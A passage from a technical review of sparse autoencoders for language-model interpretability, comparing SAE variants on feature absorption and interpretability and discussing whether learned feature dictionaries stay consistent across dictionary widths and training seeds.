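| Type | Loss recovered | Absorption, first letters | Absorption, concept families | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
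| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

The concept families are sets such as weekdays, countries and colours. SASA has much less absorption in both columns, but it loses 1.3 percent of the model's predictive performance on this scale, three to four times as much as the others. Its groups are also harder to describe in words. With six SASA directions per family, a classifier could identify the member, such as the specific weekday, 86.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for the best ordinary SAE. With 24 directions, the gap was smaller: 94.8 percent compared with 86.7 percent.

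The concept-family comparison somewhat favours SASA, because it counts a whole SASA group as one unit but counts each latent of an ordinary SAE separately. The first-letter test treats single directions the same way in both methods, and on that test SASA's advantage depends on the settings. With 60 active directions per token, a setting closer to Bloom's series, BatchTopK had slightly less first-letter absorption than SASA (9.1 against 10.7 percent).

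The groups in SASA dictionaries evidently don't remove the effect of width on absorption either. With 240 active directions, absorption on concept families rose from 37 percent at 12,288 total directions to 46 percent at 24,576 and 58 percent at 49,152. It was still lower than for the ordinary types at each width.

There is also some evidence that a model uses these groups. In contexts that called for a month, removing the part of Mistral 7B's activation that lies in one group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 percent. Removing another group that also responded to months changed it by only 0.2 percentage points. Decompositions of the Einstein latent still lack evidence of this kind of selective effect, although the Mistral result concerns a whole concept and not its parts.

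A list of groups would not be the kind of list Leask and colleagues had in mind. In the basic objective, rotating the six coordinates inside a group changes neither the reconstruction nor which groups are active, so the objective does not favor any particular directions within the group. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution puts the whole feature in one group and recovers its subspace. They do not prove this for activations that mix several features.

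Groups learned from GPT-2 small can also be too broad. One covers days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's six-dimensional space. This mixture is probably reducible in Engels and colleagues' sense, so the group probably isn't atomic. The penalty on unnecessary dimensions is meant to make groups fit their features, but in a test with known features it only reduced the average size of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 dimensions to 4.2. Group width is therefore another setting that affects the feature list.

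### The same list across widths and seeds

Other methods aim directly at agreement between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the encoder, which must compute all the activations in one step. Instead of using an encoder, its method searches for the best sparse combination of the current directions for each input, then readjusts their strengths without the sparsity penalty. On artificial data with up to 12,288 known features in 768 dimensions, it recovered nearly all of them, even in settings where ordinary SAEs failed. Across all the methods tested on these data, those whose runs agreed more also tended to recover more of the true features.

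On real vision and language models, this method produced dictionaries that were 17.6 percent more similar across seeds than the average for six types of SAE, including Matryoshka. *Aligned Training* (2026) keeps the encoder but ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction, which also made dictionaries from different seeds more alike on Gemma 2 2B. Both results compare dictionaries of the same width, and neither method made the dictionaries identical.

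Agreement across widths is partly built into a Matryoshka SAE, because the larger dictionaries contain the smaller ones. But the errors of the larger dictionaries also influence the early latents during training, so adding another level could change those latents. In the Matryoshka researchers' experiments, blocking this influence reduced absorption when few latents were active, but it worsened the model's predictions and the probing results. Even with the influence blocked, the early latents would depend on the size chosen for the first dictionary.

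The best evidence that SAEs of different widths agree comes from ordinary scaling. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70 percent of the latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. In three hierarchies, such as places and species, the two largest widths matched both the broad and the specific categories best. Some broad categories became harder to find at intermediate widths and then returned, whereas the usual view is that splitting only continues as SAEs get wider.

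This seems to conflict with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a strict hierarchy because the two theories assume different objectives. Dorrell's includes an L1 penalty, which rewards every reduction in activation. The theory of atomic features only limits how many latents can be active, so an SAE gains nothing by using fewer than the limit. The "dog" latent can therefore stay active when "labrador" fires, provided the limit suits the data.

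The same theory proves that, if atomic features exist and their strengths vary freely, no exact dictionary can use fewer active entries per input than the atomic one. A "blue square" latent can exactly replace separate "blue" and "square" latents only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. But the proof assumes that the model has an atomic dictionary, and the matches between SAEs of different widths are only indirect evidence that it does. If each persistent latent has one counterpart in the largest dictionary, the 70 percent of the smaller SAE's latents that persist account for only about 2 percent of that dictionary. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents.

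None of these methods has yet produced the same complete list across both widths and seeds. The closest results each cover part of the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more reproducible dictionary for GPT-2 by pooling latents from many seeds, but only at a single width. The matches across widths come from embedding models and cover only some of the latents.
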